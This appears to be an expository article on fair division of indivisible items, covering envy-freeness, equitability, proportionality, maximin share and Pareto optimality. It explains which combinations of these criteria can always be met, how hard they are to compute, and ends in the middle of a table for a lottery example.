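# Computing allocations that satisfy several fairness criteria at once

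## What are the criteria, and what makes a combination of them hard?

Fair division is the study of how to split a collection of things among people who value them differently. Hugo Steinhaus, Stefan Banach and Bronisław Knaster began its mathematical theory in the 1940s, and for decades most of the work dealt with things that can be cut anywhere, such as land or a cake. More recently, economists and computer scientists have turned to indivisible items, such as the heirlooms in an estate, a divorcing couple's possessions, players in a sports draft, and places in university courses. *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) surveys this later work. The basic difficulty with indivisible items is that when two people want a single painting, any way of allocating it leaves at least one of them with a grievance.

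Researchers have responded by weakening the old ideals of fairness until they become attainable. Each of the resulting criteria addresses one complaint that a person might make about a division: that somebody else got more, that she got less than her share, or that the division wastes something. People who divide things usually face several complaints at once, so it matters whether one allocation can address them all. Some combinations of criteria can always be satisfied, but others sometimes cannot, and for those a computer may take impractically long to determine whether a suitable allocation exists.

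### The model

There are n agents and a set M of m items. An allocation gives each item to exactly one agent. An agent's bundle is the set of items she receives, which may be empty. Agent i has a valuation vᵢ that assigns a number to every bundle. Unless stated otherwise, valuations are additive, meaning that a bundle's value is the sum of its items' values. An item is a good if every agent values it at zero or more, and a chore if every agent values it at zero or less. Valuations are binary if each agent values each good at 0 or 1 (each chore at 0 or −1), and normalized if every agent assigns M the same total value.

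Some problems allow only certain allocations. If each item is an edge of a graph and joins two agents, an orientation gives the item to one of those two. If the items are instead the vertices of a graph, each agent may have to receive a bundle that is connected in the graph. Agents may also have unequal entitlements, or weights, as when a will leaves one heir twice as much as another, but all the criteria below assume equal entitlements.

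### The criteria, on one instance

Two agents value four goods as follows.

| | a | b | c | d | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Agent 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 10 |

One way to divide the items, the crossed allocation, gives b, c and d to agent 1 and a to agent 2, and each agent values her bundle at 4. Another, the matched allocation, gives a to agent 1 and b, c and d to agent 2, and each agent values her bundle at 6.

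An allocation is envy-free (EF) if no agent values another's bundle above her own. The crossed allocation is not EF, because each agent values her own bundle at 4 and the other's at 6. Envy-freeness up to one good (EF1) allows envy that would disappear if some one good were removed from the envied bundle. The crossed allocation is EF1, because without a, agent 2's bundle is empty, and without b, agent 1's bundle is worth only 3 to agent 2. Envy-freeness up to any good (EFX) is stricter. The envy must disappear whichever good is removed, so it is enough to check the least valuable one. The crossed allocation is not EFX, because without d, agent 1's bundle is still worth 5 to agent 2, who values her own at 4.

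An allocation is equitable (EQ) if all agents value their own bundles equally. The crossed allocation is equitable because both agents value their bundles at 4, even though they would rather swap. EQ1 and EQX relax equitability as EF1 and EFX relax envy-freeness. Under EQ1, the less happy agent must be at least as happy as the happier one would be after losing some one good, and under EQX this must hold whichever good is removed. Doubling one agent's values doesn't change who envies whom but can destroy equitability, so *Simultaneous Envy and Equitability Guarantees* (Hosseini, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) assumes normalized valuations. Equitability also seems to matter to people. *Equitable Allocations of Indivisible Goods* (Freeman, Sikdar and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment by Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe in which subjects who bargained over indivisible goods settled on equitable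 outcomes far more often than on envy-free ones.

Proportionality (PROP) requires that each of n agents receive at least 1/n of her total value, which is 5 here, regardless of what the others hold. Both agents receive less than this in the crossed allocation, but it satisfies PROP1, which requires only that each agent would reach 1/n after adding one good from outside her bundle.

The economist Eric Budish introduced the maximin share (MMS) in 2011 as a fairness threshold that accounts for indivisibility. An agent's maximin share is the most she can guarantee herself if she splits the items into n bundles and receives the worst one. Agent 1 can do no better than splitting the goods into {a} and {b, c, d}, so her share is 4. Agent 2 can split them into {a, d} and {b, c}, worth 5 each, so her share is 5. The crossed allocation gives agent 1 her share but gives agent 2 a bundle worth 4 to her,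 one less than her share.

Pareto optimality (PO) rules out waste by requiring that no other allocation make someone better off and nobody worse off. The crossed allocation is not PO, since the matched one raises both agents' values from 4 to 6. Fractional Pareto optimality (fPO) is strictly stronger, requiring that no such improvement exist even among allocations that split items. For example, say one agent values x and y at 4 and 3 and holds x, while another values them at 2 and 1 and holds y. No reassignment of whole items helps one agent without hurting the other. But if the first agent takes y and half of x, and the second takes the other half of x, the first agent's value rises from 4 to 5 and the second's stays at 1, so the original allocation is PO but not fPO.

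The matched allocation meets every criterion in this list. It is even fPO, because each good goes to an agent who values it most, which maximizes the total value.

The exact conditions follow, where g is a single item, μᵢ is agent i's maximin share, and each line holds for all agents i and j. If a bundle is empty, the clause about removing an item from it does not apply. For chores, the item is removed from the bundle of the agent who is badly off, as in the definitions of envy in *EFX for Additive Chores* (He and Tao, 2026).

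| Criterion | Goods | Chores |
|---|---|---|
| EF | vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ) | the same |
| EF1 / EFX | vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ − g) for some / every g in Aⱼ | vᵢ(Aᵢ − g) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ) for some / every g in Aᵢ |
| EQ | vᵢ(Aᵢ) = vⱼ(Aⱼ) | the same |
| EQ1 / EQX | vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vⱼ(Aⱼ − g) for some / every g in Aⱼ | vᵢ(Aᵢ − g) ≥ vⱼ(Aⱼ) for some / every g in Aᵢ |
| PROP | vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(M)/n | the same |
| PROP1 | PROP, or vᵢ(Aᵢ + g) ≥ vᵢ(M)/n for some g outside Aᵢ | PROP, or vᵢ(Aᵢ − g) ≥ vᵢ(M)/n for some g in Aᵢ |
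| MMS | vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ μᵢ | the same |
| PO / fPO | no whole / split allocation B has vᵢ(Bᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aᵢ) for all i, with one inequality strict | the same |

### Which criteria imply which

EF implies EFX, which implies EF1; EQ implies EQX, which implies EQ1; and fPO implies PO. More implications hold for additive goods. EF implies PROP, because an agent who envies nobody values their own bundle at least as much as the average of the n bundles. PROP implies MMS, because the worst of n bundles is never worth more than the average, so a maximin share is at most vᵢ(M)/n. EF1 implies PROP1. To see this, let g be the good agent i values most outside their own bundle. EF1 gives vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ) − vᵢ(g) for each other agent j, and adding these inequalities yields vᵢ(Aᵢ) + vᵢ(g) ≥ vᵢ(M)/n.

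With two agents, PROP and EF are equivalent, but with three, an allocation can satisfy PROP and not EF. In an example from Amanatidis and colleagues, an agent values four goods at 10, 6, 6 and 8 and receives the first. She has exactly a third of her total value of 30, yet she envies whoever holds the two goods she values at 6.

When there are two agents and every good has positive value, any MMS allocation is also EFX. Suppose agent 1 still envied agent 2 after some good g was removed from agent 2's bundle. Moving g to her own bundle would then give a split in which she values both parts more than her current bundle, so her maximin share would exceed what she holds. The converse fails. If both agents value five goods at 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, each has a maximin share of 6, but the split into {3, 2} and {3, 2, 2} is EFX and leaves one of them with 5. With more agents, one can apply the two-agent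 MMS test to every pair of agents and their combined goods. Any allocation that passes for every pair is EFX and gives each agent at least half her maximin share, a result that *Comparing Approximate Relaxations of Envy-Freeness* (2018) credits to Ioannis Caragiannis and co-authors.

Neither envy-freeness nor equitability implies the other unless all agents have the same valuation. In that case, as Freeman and colleagues observe, EF, EF1 and EFX are the same conditions as EQ, EQ1 and EQX, respectively.

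### Which criteria can always be met

PO alone is easy to achieve by giving each item to an agent who values it most. The exact fairness criteria EF, EQ and PROP can each be impossible to satisfy, even with two agents and one good.

EF1 allocations always exist. The standard proof is an algorithm called envy-cycle elimination, which hands out the goods one at a time. Lipton, Markakis and colleagues published it in 2004 in *On Approximately Fair Allocations of Indivisible Goods*.

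1. Draw an arrow from each agent to every agent she envies.
2. If some agent has no arrow pointing at her, give her the next good.
3. If everyone is envied, the arrows contain a cycle. Give each agent on the cycle the bundle of the agent she points to, and repeat until someone is free of envy from others.

On the instance above, suppose the algorithm gives a to agent 2. Agent 1 then envies agent 2, so the algorithm gives agent 1 b and then c. Agent 2 then values {b, c} at 5 and her own bundle at 4, while agent 1 values a at 6 and her own bundle at 3. Because they envy each other, the algorithm swaps their bundles. It can then give d to either agent, and giving it to agent 2 produces the matched allocation.

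The outcome is always EF1 because nobody envied a bundle's owner when the last good was added to it. Without that good, nobody would envy the bundle's current owner either, since bundles change hands intact and no agent's value for their own bundle ever falls. Each swap removes at least one arrow and each new good adds at most n, so there are at most nm swaps and about mn³ steps. The argument works for any valuation, additive or not, that is monotone, meaning extra goods never lower a bundle's value.

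EQX allocations always exist too. Laurent Gourvès and co-authors found a greedy rule that finds one when values are additive: the least satisfied agent repeatedly picks her favourite remaining good. The latest good in any bundle is then its owner's least favourite, and she was the worst off just before she took it. The leximin allocation makes the lowest value as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. Freeman and colleagues proved that it is both EQX and PO when every good has positive value to everyone. If the happiest agent could lose a good and still be ahead of the unhappiest, giving that good to the unhappiest would raise the minimum or leave fewer agents at it.

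The leximin argument can fail when agents value some goods at zero. Freeman and colleagues give an example with three agents and six goods. Agent 1 values only the first three goods, and agents 2 and 3 value only the other three, each at 1. If every good goes to an agent who values it, agent 1 gets a value of 3 and either agent 2 or agent 3 gets at most 1, so the allocation is not EQ1.

David Kurokawa, Ariel Procaccia and Junxing Wang constructed instances with three or more agents in which no allocation gives everyone her maximin share (MMS). But with three agents and nine items, there is always an allocation that gives each agent at least 39/40 of hers, according to *A tight negative example for MMS fair allocations* (2021).

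The existence of EFX allocations stayed an open question the longest. Procaccia called it "fair division's most enigmatic question", and in Quanta Magazine's *With a Counterexample, Mathematicians Show That It's an Unfair World* (2026) Caragiannis describes EFX as the available property "closest to fairness". Two agents can always reach an EFX allocation if one divides the goods into two bundles, either of which would satisfy her in the EFX sense, and the other chooses. Bhaskar Ray Chaudhury, Jugal Garg and Kurt Mehlhorn proved in 2020 that an EFX allocation also always exists for three agents with additive valuations.

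Akrami, Mackenzie and colleagues (2026), in *EFX Need Not Exist*, showed that the guarantee can fail when valuations are not additive. Their counterexample has three agents and eight goods. The valuations are submodular, meaning that a good adds less value to a bundle the more the bundle already contains. More specifically, they are weighted-coverage valuations. Each good covers certain features, and a bundle is worth the total weight of the features it covers. There are two goods each of types A, B and C, plus x and y. The agents a, b and c each have their own type.

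The construction has two stages. In the first, each agent judges a bundle by its best pair. Her favorite pair is a good of her own type with y, followed by one good of each of the other two types, then a good of her own type with x. With these preferences, the only EFX allocation, up to renaming, gives {A, y} to agent a, {B, C, C, x} to b and {A, B} to c. The second stage makes the triple {B, C, x} worth more to a than any pair, and does the same for b and c with their types renamed. Now a envies b even after b loses one C, so this allocation is no longer EFX. The change creates no new EFX allocation, because every upgraded triple contains x. At most one agent can therefore hold such a triple, and the other two get pairs that leave no place for y.

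Akrami and colleagues first found a counterexample with a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to make a logical formula true. Their counterexample was a table ranking all 256 bundles for each agent. In *Counterexamples to EFX for Submodular and Subadditive Valuations*, Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026) then built a symmetric one that a reader can check by hand. Eight goods is the fewest possible for a counterexample with three agents, because an EFX allocation exists for all monotone valuations with seven or fewer.

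Alkassar, Ashuri and colleagues (2026), in *EFX Exists for Three Agents with One General Valuation*, proved that three agents have an EFX allocation whenever two of them are compatible. Two agents are incompatible if they disagree in a specific way: some set of goods has two splits, P and Q, such that one agent values both parts of P above both parts of Q and the other agent does the opposite. Agents with additive valuations never disagree in this way, because one part of any split is worth at most half the total and the other at least half.

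For additive goods and four or more agents, the question is still open. Mahabadi, Ramakrishnan and Tarnawski (2026) described it as open that October in *Pareto Inefficiency of EFX*. The known cases that Alkassar and colleagues listed at the end of November are all special ones, such as four agents with at most nine goods, or any number of agents with at most three distinct valuations.

With additive chores, by contrast, He and Tao found that for every number of agents from four on, some instances have no EFX allocation. Their smallest example has four agents and 13 chores. Three large chores have cost 20 for every agent. Five small chores have cost 1 for agents 1 and 2 and cost 7 for agents 3 and 4, and for another five these costs are reversed. He and Tao show that in an EFX allocation no agent can take two large chores, so one agent, say agent 1, has none, and that her bundle must cost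 at least 20 for every agent. It must therefore contain at least three small chores of each kind. Her bundle then costs her at least 24, or 23 after she drops the least costly chore, so each of the other three bundles must cost at least 23 for her. Each of those contains a large chore, so it also needs either one chore that costs her 7 or three that cost her 1. At most two small chores of each kind remain, which is enough for only two of the three bundles.

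### Existence, search and decision

For any criterion or combination of criteria, one can ask whether every instance has a suitable allocation, how fast an algorithm can find one, and how fast an algorithm can decide whether a given instance has one. If every instance has one, there is nothing to decide, but finding one may still be hard. EF1 allocations always exist and are easy to find. EFX allocations always exist for two agents with submodular valuations, but finding one is PLS-complete. PLS is the class of search problems that can be solved by improving a solution step by step until no step improves it further. This process always ends, but it may take exponentially many steps, and nobody knows a fast method for the hardest problems in the class. For exact envy-freeness, deciding whether an instance has a suitable allocation is already hard.

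Computer scientists define how hard a problem is by how running time grows with the length of the input, with numbers written in digits. A yes-or-no question is in P if an algorithm answers it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of that length. It is in NP if every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. "Does this instance have an envy-free allocation?" is in NP, because the allocation is the proof and checking it takes a few sums. A question is in coNP if every "no" has such a proof. "Is this allocation Pareto optimal?" is in coNP, because an allocation that dominates it proves the "no". A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. No polynomial-time algorithm solves an NP-hard problem unless P = NP, which few researchers expect.

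The basic hardness proof in fair division starts from PARTITION, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether positive integers s₁, …, sₘ can be divided into two groups with equal sums. Lipton and colleagues turn the integers into goods and give two agents the same valuation, with good k worth sₖ to both. In an envy-free allocation, each agent's bundle is worth at least as much as the other's, so both are worth exactly half the total. Conversely, any equal division of the integers is an envy-free allocation. Deciding whether an envy-free allocation exists is therefore NP-hard, even for two agents with identical valuations. By the same reduction, it is also NP-hard to decide whether an EQ or PROP allocation exists. MMS allocations always exist for two agents, but finding one is NP-hard because, when the agents have identical valuations, it requires finding the most even split of the goods.

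This kind of hardness depends on large numbers. An algorithm can solve PARTITION by going through the integers in turn and keeping a list of all the sums reachable so far. The list never has more than S + 1 entries, where S is the total of the integers, so the algorithm takes about m times S steps. That is practical if the values are prices in whole dollars, but not if they have forty digits each. This is a pseudo-polynomial time algorithm, and an NP-hard problem that has one is weakly NP-hard.

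A strongly NP-hard problem stays hard even when its numbers are small, and it has no pseudo-polynomial algorithm unless P = NP. The standard example is 3-PARTITION, which asks whether one can divide 3r integers into r groups with equal sums. The reduction above also works from 3-PARTITION if we use r identical agents instead of two, so deciding whether an EF or EQ allocation exists is strongly NP-complete when the number of agents is unlimited.

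Without additivity, a valuation may need a separate number for each of the 2ᵐ bundles, so even reading the input can take exponential time. Lipton and colleagues studied algorithms that look up these values one at a time, and proved that any deterministic algorithm for minimizing envy needs exponentially many lookups in the worst case, whether or not P = NP.

### Why guarantees that hold singly can clash

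EF1 allocations always exist, and so do EQ1 allocations, but there may be no allocation that is both. Envy-cycle elimination gives the next good to an agent nobody envies, while the greedy rule for EQX gives it to the agent with the lowest value for their own bundle, who may be someone else. Hosseini and colleagues found an example with binary, normalized valuations in which no allocation of the goods is both EF1 and EQ1.

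A small example from Benjamin Plaut and Tim Roughgarden, which Mahabadi and colleagues retell, has three goods. Agent 1 values them at 2, 1 and 0, and agent 2 at 2, 0 and 1. EFX allocations and Pareto optimal allocations both exist, but no allocation is both. Whoever gets the first good must get nothing else, because the other agent values the remaining two goods at only 1 in total. If the first good came with another, she would still envy its owner after the other good was removed. So in any EFX allocation, one agent takes the first good and the other takes the remaining two. One of those two is worth 0 to her and 1 to the agent with the first good, so handing it over would make that agent better off without hurting her.

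The example depends on counting the removal of goods that the envious agent values at zero. The original definition of EFX, by Caragiannis and co-authors, counted only goods she values positively. Under that weaker definition, the example no longer shows a conflict. Mahabadi and colleagues have now shown that a conflict can also arise without any zeros, in an instance with four agents and eight goods whose values are all between 1 and 7. Two of the goods are so valuable that EFX requires each to be some agent's only good. The other six then cannot all go to the agents who value them most, and in every case some exchange of goods would make at least one agent better off and none worse off. The instance has only 65,536 allocations, so a computer can check them all.

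When criteria can clash in this way, we also have to decide whether a given instance has an allocation that meets them all, and this can be hard even if each criterion is easy to meet alone. A greedy rule finds an EQ1 allocation, and a Pareto optimal one is also easy to find, yet Freeman and colleagues proved that deciding whether some allocation is both is strongly NP-hard when goods may have zero value. With Pareto optimality, even checking a proposed allocation can be hard, because it means ruling out every allocation that might dominate it, so the decision problems for some combinations that include Pareto optimality belong to classes above NP.

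## Can an allocation limit envy and inequality at the same time?

EF1 and EQ1 are the same condition when all agents have the same valuation. Hosseini and colleagues proved that if even one agent's valuation differs from the rest, an allocation satisfying both may not exist. With two agents and normalized valuations, the criteria are always compatible. With more agents, compatibility depends on the number of agents, the values they may hold, and whether the items are goods or chores.

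### A common scale

An agent's envy depends only on how that agent values the two bundles being compared, but equitability requires comparing values across agents, so valuations must be normalized to a common scale. The fair division website Spliddit does this by requiring every user's values to add up to the same number.

Without a common scale for valuations, EF1 and EQ1 can conflict even for two agents. Suppose agent 1 values each of four goods at 1 and agent 2 values each at 0. Agent 2's bundle is always worth 0 to her, so EQ1 lets agent 1 have at most one good. Agent 2 then has at least three, and agent 1 still envies her after one of them is removed.

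Deciding whether two agents with unnormalized valuations have an allocation that is both EF1 and EQ1 is also NP-hard. The proof reduces from PARTITION. Both agents value the ordinary goods at the given integers, which sum to S. Agent 1 also values each of three dummy goods at more than S, while agent 2 values them at 0. If agent 1 had two dummies, she would be better off than agent 2 even after losing one, which violates EQ1. If agent 2 had all three, agent 1 would envy her even after one was removed, which violates EF1. So agent 1 has one dummy and agent 2 has two. EQ1 then requires that agent 1's ordinary goods be worth no more than agent 2's, since removing agent 1's dummy leaves only her ordinary goods. EF1 requires that they be worth no less, since removing one of agent 2's dummies leaves each agent with one. A suitable allocation therefore exists exactly when the integers can be split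 into two sets with equal sums.

### Three agents and six goods

Normalization is not enough when there are three or more agents. Hosseini and colleagues constructed an instance for each such number of agents, and the smallest case follows.

| | Good a | Each of the other five goods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.05 |
| Agent 3 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 1.05 |

Agents 1 and 2 can't both have a, so one of them gets a value of at most 0.05. If agent 3 had two goods, she would still have 0.175 after losing one, which violates EQ1. She therefore has at most one good, and agents 1 and 2 have at least five between them. One of them has three or more, and agent 3 values that bundle at 0.35 or more even after one good is removed. Her own bundle is worth at most 0.175 to her, so the allocation is not EF1.

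Freeman and colleagues had already found a similar instance in 2019, with three agents, seven goods and unnormalized valuations. No allocation of all the goods in it satisfies both EQ1 and PROP1, which is weaker than EF1. By contrast, Noga Alon showed in 1987 that a cake always has a division that is exactly envy-free and exactly equitable.

Such conflicts seem uncommon in practice. Freeman and colleagues computed an allocation that maximizes the product of the agents' values for each of 914 real instances from Spliddit in which every value was positive. More than 80% of these instances had three agents and six goods. Such allocations are always EF1, and over 94% of them were also EQ1. In 1,000 random instances with five agents and 20 goods, over 88% were also EQ1.

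### Two agents

The greedy rule for EQX, in which the agent with the lower value picks her favorite remaining good, ignores envy. Consider this instance:

| | a | b | c | d | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Agent 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

If agent 1 goes first, she takes a, and agent 2 then takes b, c and d to catch up with her. Each agent values her own bundle at 3, so the allocation is exactly equitable. But agent 1 values agent 2's bundle at 6, and at 4 after one good is removed, so the allocation is not EF1.

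Hosseini and colleagues changed which good the agent picks. The agent with the lower value still goes next, but takes the good for which her value exceeds the other agent's by the most. Agent 1 values a at 3 less than agent 2 does and each of the other goods at 1 more, so she starts with b. Agent 2 takes a and has a value of 6. Agent 1 then takes c and d, which also brings her to 6. Now neither agent envies the other.

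The new rule works because, at every stage, each bundle is worth at least as much to its owner as to the other agent. Let Δ(g) = v₁(g) − v₂(g). Because of normalization, these differences sum to zero over all the goods. If the differences in agent 1's bundle had a negative sum, the bundle would contain a good g with Δ(g) < 0, and some good h outside it would have Δ(h) > 0. When agent 1 took g, h must already have been gone, or agent 1 would have taken h instead. So agent 2 took h while g was still available, which contradicts the rule because g suited agent 2 better. The same argument applies to agent 2's bundle.

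Now suppose agent 1 ends up with the lower value, and let g be the last good that agent 2 took. Just before agent 2 took g, its value was no higher than agent 1's, and agent 1's value has not fallen since. Hence v₁(A₁) ≥ v₂(A₂ − g), so the allocation is EQ1. By the invariant, v₂(A₂ − g) ≥ v₁(A₂ − g), so agent 1 doesn't envy agent 2 once g is removed. Agent 2 doesn't envy agent 1, because v₂(A₂) ≥ v₁(A₁) ≥ v₂(A₁). The allocation is therefore also EF1.

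Two agents with normalized valuations can even have EFX and EQX together. Benjamin Plaut and Tim Roughgarden's leximin++ rule makes the lower of the two values as high as possible, then gives the agent who has it as many goods as possible, and finally maximizes the higher value. Suppose agent 1 is worse off. If she were still behind after agent 2 lost some good g, moving g to her would raise the minimum, or leave it unchanged and give her an extra good. If she still envied agent 2 after g was removed, we could move g to her bundle and let agent 2 choose between the two new bundles. Agent 2 would get at least half of her own total value, and whichever bundle remained would be better for agent 1 under the rule. In both cases, the original allocation could not have been leximin++. The greedy algorithm takes polynomial time, but finding a leximin++ allocation is hard in general.

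For chores, a mirror image of the greedy algorithm still finds an EF1 and EQ1 allocation for two agents, but EFX and EQX can conflict. Suppose agent 1 values three chores at 0, −1 and −2, and agent 2 values them at −2, −1 and 0. The obvious allocation gives each agent the chore she values at 0 and gives the middle one to, say, agent 2. Agent 1's value is then 0 and agent 2's is −1. This violates EQX, because agent 2's value is still −1 after removing the chore she values at 0. Every other allocation violates EFX or EQX. If the definitions only covered removing chores with negative values, the obvious allocation would satisfy both.

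### Binary goods and up to seven agents

With binary valuations, each agent either wants a good or doesn't, and normalization means that everyone wants the same number of goods. An allocation is both EF1 and EQ1 when the agents' values for their own bundles differ by at most one and no agent values another's bundle at more than one above her own.

An allocation that limits both envy and inequality may have to give goods to agents who don't want them. Suppose agents 1 and 2 want the same three goods, and agent 3 wants three others. Either agent 1 or agent 2 gets at most one good she wants. If agent 3 got all three of hers, she would have at least two more than that agent, so one of agent 3's goods must go to agent 1 or 2, who doesn't want it. Requiring PO as well rules this out and makes the combination harder to achieve.

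An algorithm by Hosseini and colleagues always finds an allocation that is both EF1 and EQ1 for up to seven agents, in polynomial time. It first sets aside the goods that nobody wants, which can go to anyone at the end.

1. **Flow.** Find the largest number t such that every agent can have t goods she wants at the same time. Then allocate some of the goods so that each agent has t or t + 1, all of them goods she wants, and as many agents as possible have t + 1. Standard methods for network flow do both.
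2. **Swaps.** Let S be the set of agents who want a leftover good, together with those who want a good held by someone already in S. If everyone in S wants some leftover good, and someone in S holds a good that not all of S wants, exchange the two. Repeat until no such exchange is possible.
3. **Scattering.** Give each leftover good to an agent who doesn't want it, choosing the recipient so that nobody comes to value her bundle at more than t + 1.

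Every agent in S has t + 1 goods, since otherwise a chain of transfers would let one more agent reach t + 1. Giving a leftover good to an agent who wants it would raise that agent to t + 2 while some agent still has only t. Scattering the leftover goods instead keeps every agent's own value at t or t + 1, so the allocation is EQ1. It is also EF1 because of the limit on how much any agent values another's bundle.

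The last step, showing that scattering never gets stuck, uses the limit of seven. Let S have s members, and let r be the number of agents outside S. The outside agents don't want any leftover good or anything that S holds, so all the goods they want are in their own r bundles. Each of these bundles contains at most t + 1 goods, and at least one contains only t. Everyone wants the same number of goods, so that number is at most r(t + 1) − 1. An agent in S already has t + 1 of the goods she wants, so other agents hold at most (r − 1)(t + 1) − 1 of them.

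Suppose that q agents, fewer than all of S, want some leftover good and that no recipient is available. Then each of the other n − q bundles is already worth t + 1 to one of these q agents, so one of them must value at least ⌈(n − q)/q⌉ of those bundles at t + 1. If this number is at least r − 1, she wants at least (r − 1)(t + 1) goods outside her own bundle, which contradicts the bound. A short calculation shows that it is at least r − 1 whenever sr ≤ 2n − 2. Since s + r = n, the product sr is at most n²/4. The condition therefore always holds for seven agents, where sr is at most 12 and 2n − 2 is 12, but it can fail for eight, where sr can be 16 and 2n − 2 is 14. The swaps handle the remaining case, in which everyone in S wants the leftover good, and a similar count works there.

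With eight agents, the counting argument no longer guarantees that scattering succeeds. Hosseini and colleagues give an example with 17 goods in which scattering without the swaps would get stuck from one of the possible starting allocations, but the algorithm with swaps still finds a suitable allocation. They also show that neither criterion can be strengthened in general, even for few agents. In an instance with 18 goods, one agent wants nine of them and five agents want the other nine. No allocation there is both EF1 and EQX, or both EFX and EQ1.

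### 113 agents and 341 goods

For larger numbers of agents, even binary and normalized valuations do not guarantee an allocation that is both EF1 and EQ1. Hosseini and colleagues proved this with an instance of 113 agents and 341 goods.

Each good is labeled with one of the 31 five-bit strings other than 00000, and there are eleven goods with each label, or 341 in total. Each agent's type is also one of these 31 strings. An agent of type a wants a good with label x if the number of positions where both a and x have a 1 is even (zero counts as even). Flipping the bit of x at a position where a has a 1 switches this number between even and odd, so exactly half of all 32 five-bit strings pass the test. One of those 16 is 00000, which is not a label, so each agent wants the goods with the other 15 labels, or 165 goods. There are 113 agents, with 83 of one type and one of each of the other 30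 types.

Suppose some allocation of all the goods were both EF1 and EQ1. The proof that this is impossible has three steps.

1. The 83 agents of the same type want the same 165 goods. If each had at least two of them, they would need 166. So one of the 83 has at most one good she wants, and by EQ1 nobody has more than two.
2. For any four goods, some agent wants all of them. Her type must pass the test for four labels, which gives four parity equations in five unknown bits. Four such equations always leave at least one bit free, so they have a solution other than 00000.
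3. No bundle can contain four goods. If one did, an agent who wants all four would value it at 3 or more after any one good was removed, and her own bundle is worth at most 2 to her. That would violate EF1. So each bundle has at most three goods, and 113 agents can hold at most 339 of the 341.

The margin is only two goods, and eleven is the smallest number of goods per label for which the count works. With ten, the same construction would give 310 goods and 106 agents, who could hold up to 318 goods.

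The cases from 8 to 112 agents remain open. The example also does not prove that the combination can fail for every number of agents above 113, since adding an agent changes the count. The wide gap may reflect the limits of the proof techniques more than the point where the guarantee breaks down.

The example relies on types whose wishes overlap in many different ways. The guarantee holds for any number of agents if their wishes are laminar, so that any two agents' sets of wanted goods are either disjoint or nested. Since these sets all have the same size, k, nested sets are identical, so the agents fall into groups that want entirely different goods. Let r be the size of the largest group and u be k/r rounded down. Each agent gets u or u + 1 of the goods her group wants. Any goods left over from a smaller group are spread evenly over the members of a largest group, who don't want them. Nobody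 then values any bundle at more than u + 1.

This too depends on binary valuations. Suppose agents 1 and 2 value only the same single good, at 6, and agent 3 values only six other goods, at 1 each. At least one of agents 1 and 2 gets nothing she values, so EQ1 limits agent 3 to at most one of her six goods. The other five or more go to agents 1 and 2, so one of them gets at least three, and agent 3 still envies her after any one good is removed.

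### Chores

With binary valuations, chores are much easier than goods. For chores, an allocation that is both EFX and EQX always exists for any number of agents, even without normalization, and Hosseini and colleagues gave a polynomial-time algorithm that finds one. Giving an agent a chore she doesn't mind can't make her bundle more attractive to others, whereas giving her a good she doesn't want can, which limits the scattering of goods.

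An allocation is EF1 and EQ1 if it divides the chores that everyone dislikes as evenly as possible, so that each agent has k or k + 1 of them, and gives every other chore to someone who doesn't mind it. Each agent then values her own bundle at −k or −(k + 1), and nobody values any bundle at more than −k. But the allocation may not be EFX or EQX, because an agent at −(k + 1) may also hold a chore she doesn't mind, and removing that chore doesn't raise her value.

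The algorithm therefore puts the extra chores into bundles before deciding who gets which bundle. Whenever an agent values some bundle at −k and there are unassigned chores she doesn't mind, the algorithm adds all of those chores to that bundle and marks it with her name, replacing any earlier name. If the chores run out, the algorithm gives each marked bundle to the agent whose name is on it, who still values it at −k.

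Otherwise, each bundle that began with k chores now has a different agent's name on it, and these agents dislike all the remaining chores. If enough chores remain to add one to each of these bundles, everyone ends up at −(k + 1), and any chores still left go to agents who don't mind them. If too few remain, the agents whose names are on no bundle take the bundles with k + 1 chores and leave. The algorithm then starts again with the other agents, who all dislike the leftover chores.

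EF1 and EQ1 are also compatible for restricted-additive chores, where each chore has a fixed cost and each agent bears either that cost or none. Any chore that costs some agent nothing goes to such an agent. All agents have the same cost for each remaining chore, so EF1 and EQ1 are the same condition for those chores. For normalized chores in general, an allocation satisfying both may not exist when there are three or more agents, as is also true for goods.

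### Does a lottery help?

If no single allocation treats everyone equally, one can choose among several at random. A lottery has a property *ex ante* if the property holds for the agents' expected values before the draw, and *ex post* if every allocation that might be drawn has it. Giving everything to one agent chosen at random is envy-free ex ante, and also equitable ex ante if valuations are normalized, but it is as unfair as possible ex post. Researchers therefore look for lotteries that are exactly fair ex ante and approximately fair ex post.

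Haris Aziz, Rupert Freeman, Nisarg Shah and Rohit Vaish proved that every instance with additive goods has a lottery that is EF ex ante and EF1 ex post. *Simultaneously Achieving Ex-ante and Ex-post Fairness* (Aziz, 2020) later gave an algorithm that finds such a lottery with the same probabilities as a well-known rule called probabilistic serial. In this rule, all agents "eat" goods at the same speed, each always eating her favorite of those left. The fraction of a good that an agent eats is her probability of getting it. Nobody therefore envies anyone ex ante.

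To get EF1 ex post, we divide the eating into rounds in which each agent eats one good's worth. By a theorem of Garrett Birkhoff, we can then write the fractions as a lottery over allocations in which every agent gets exactly one of the goods she ate in each round. Any good that another agent ate in the second round was available throughout the first, when agent i ate goods she liked at least as much. So i values her first-round good at least as much as the other agent's second-round good, her second at least as much as the other's third, and so on. She therefore does not envy the other agent once the other's first-round good is removed.

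Equitability has no such guarantee. Bhaskar, Sethia and colleagues (2025), in *Best of Both Worlds Guarantees for Equitable Allocations*, studied lotteries that are EQ ex ante and EQ1 ex post. For two agents with normalized valuations, they proved that there is always an EQ1 allocation in which agent 1 is at least as well off as agent 2, and another in which agent 2 is at least as well off as agent 1. Choosing between them with suitable probabilities makes the expected values equal. But with three agents and four goods, this can fail:

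| | a | b | c | d | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 8 |
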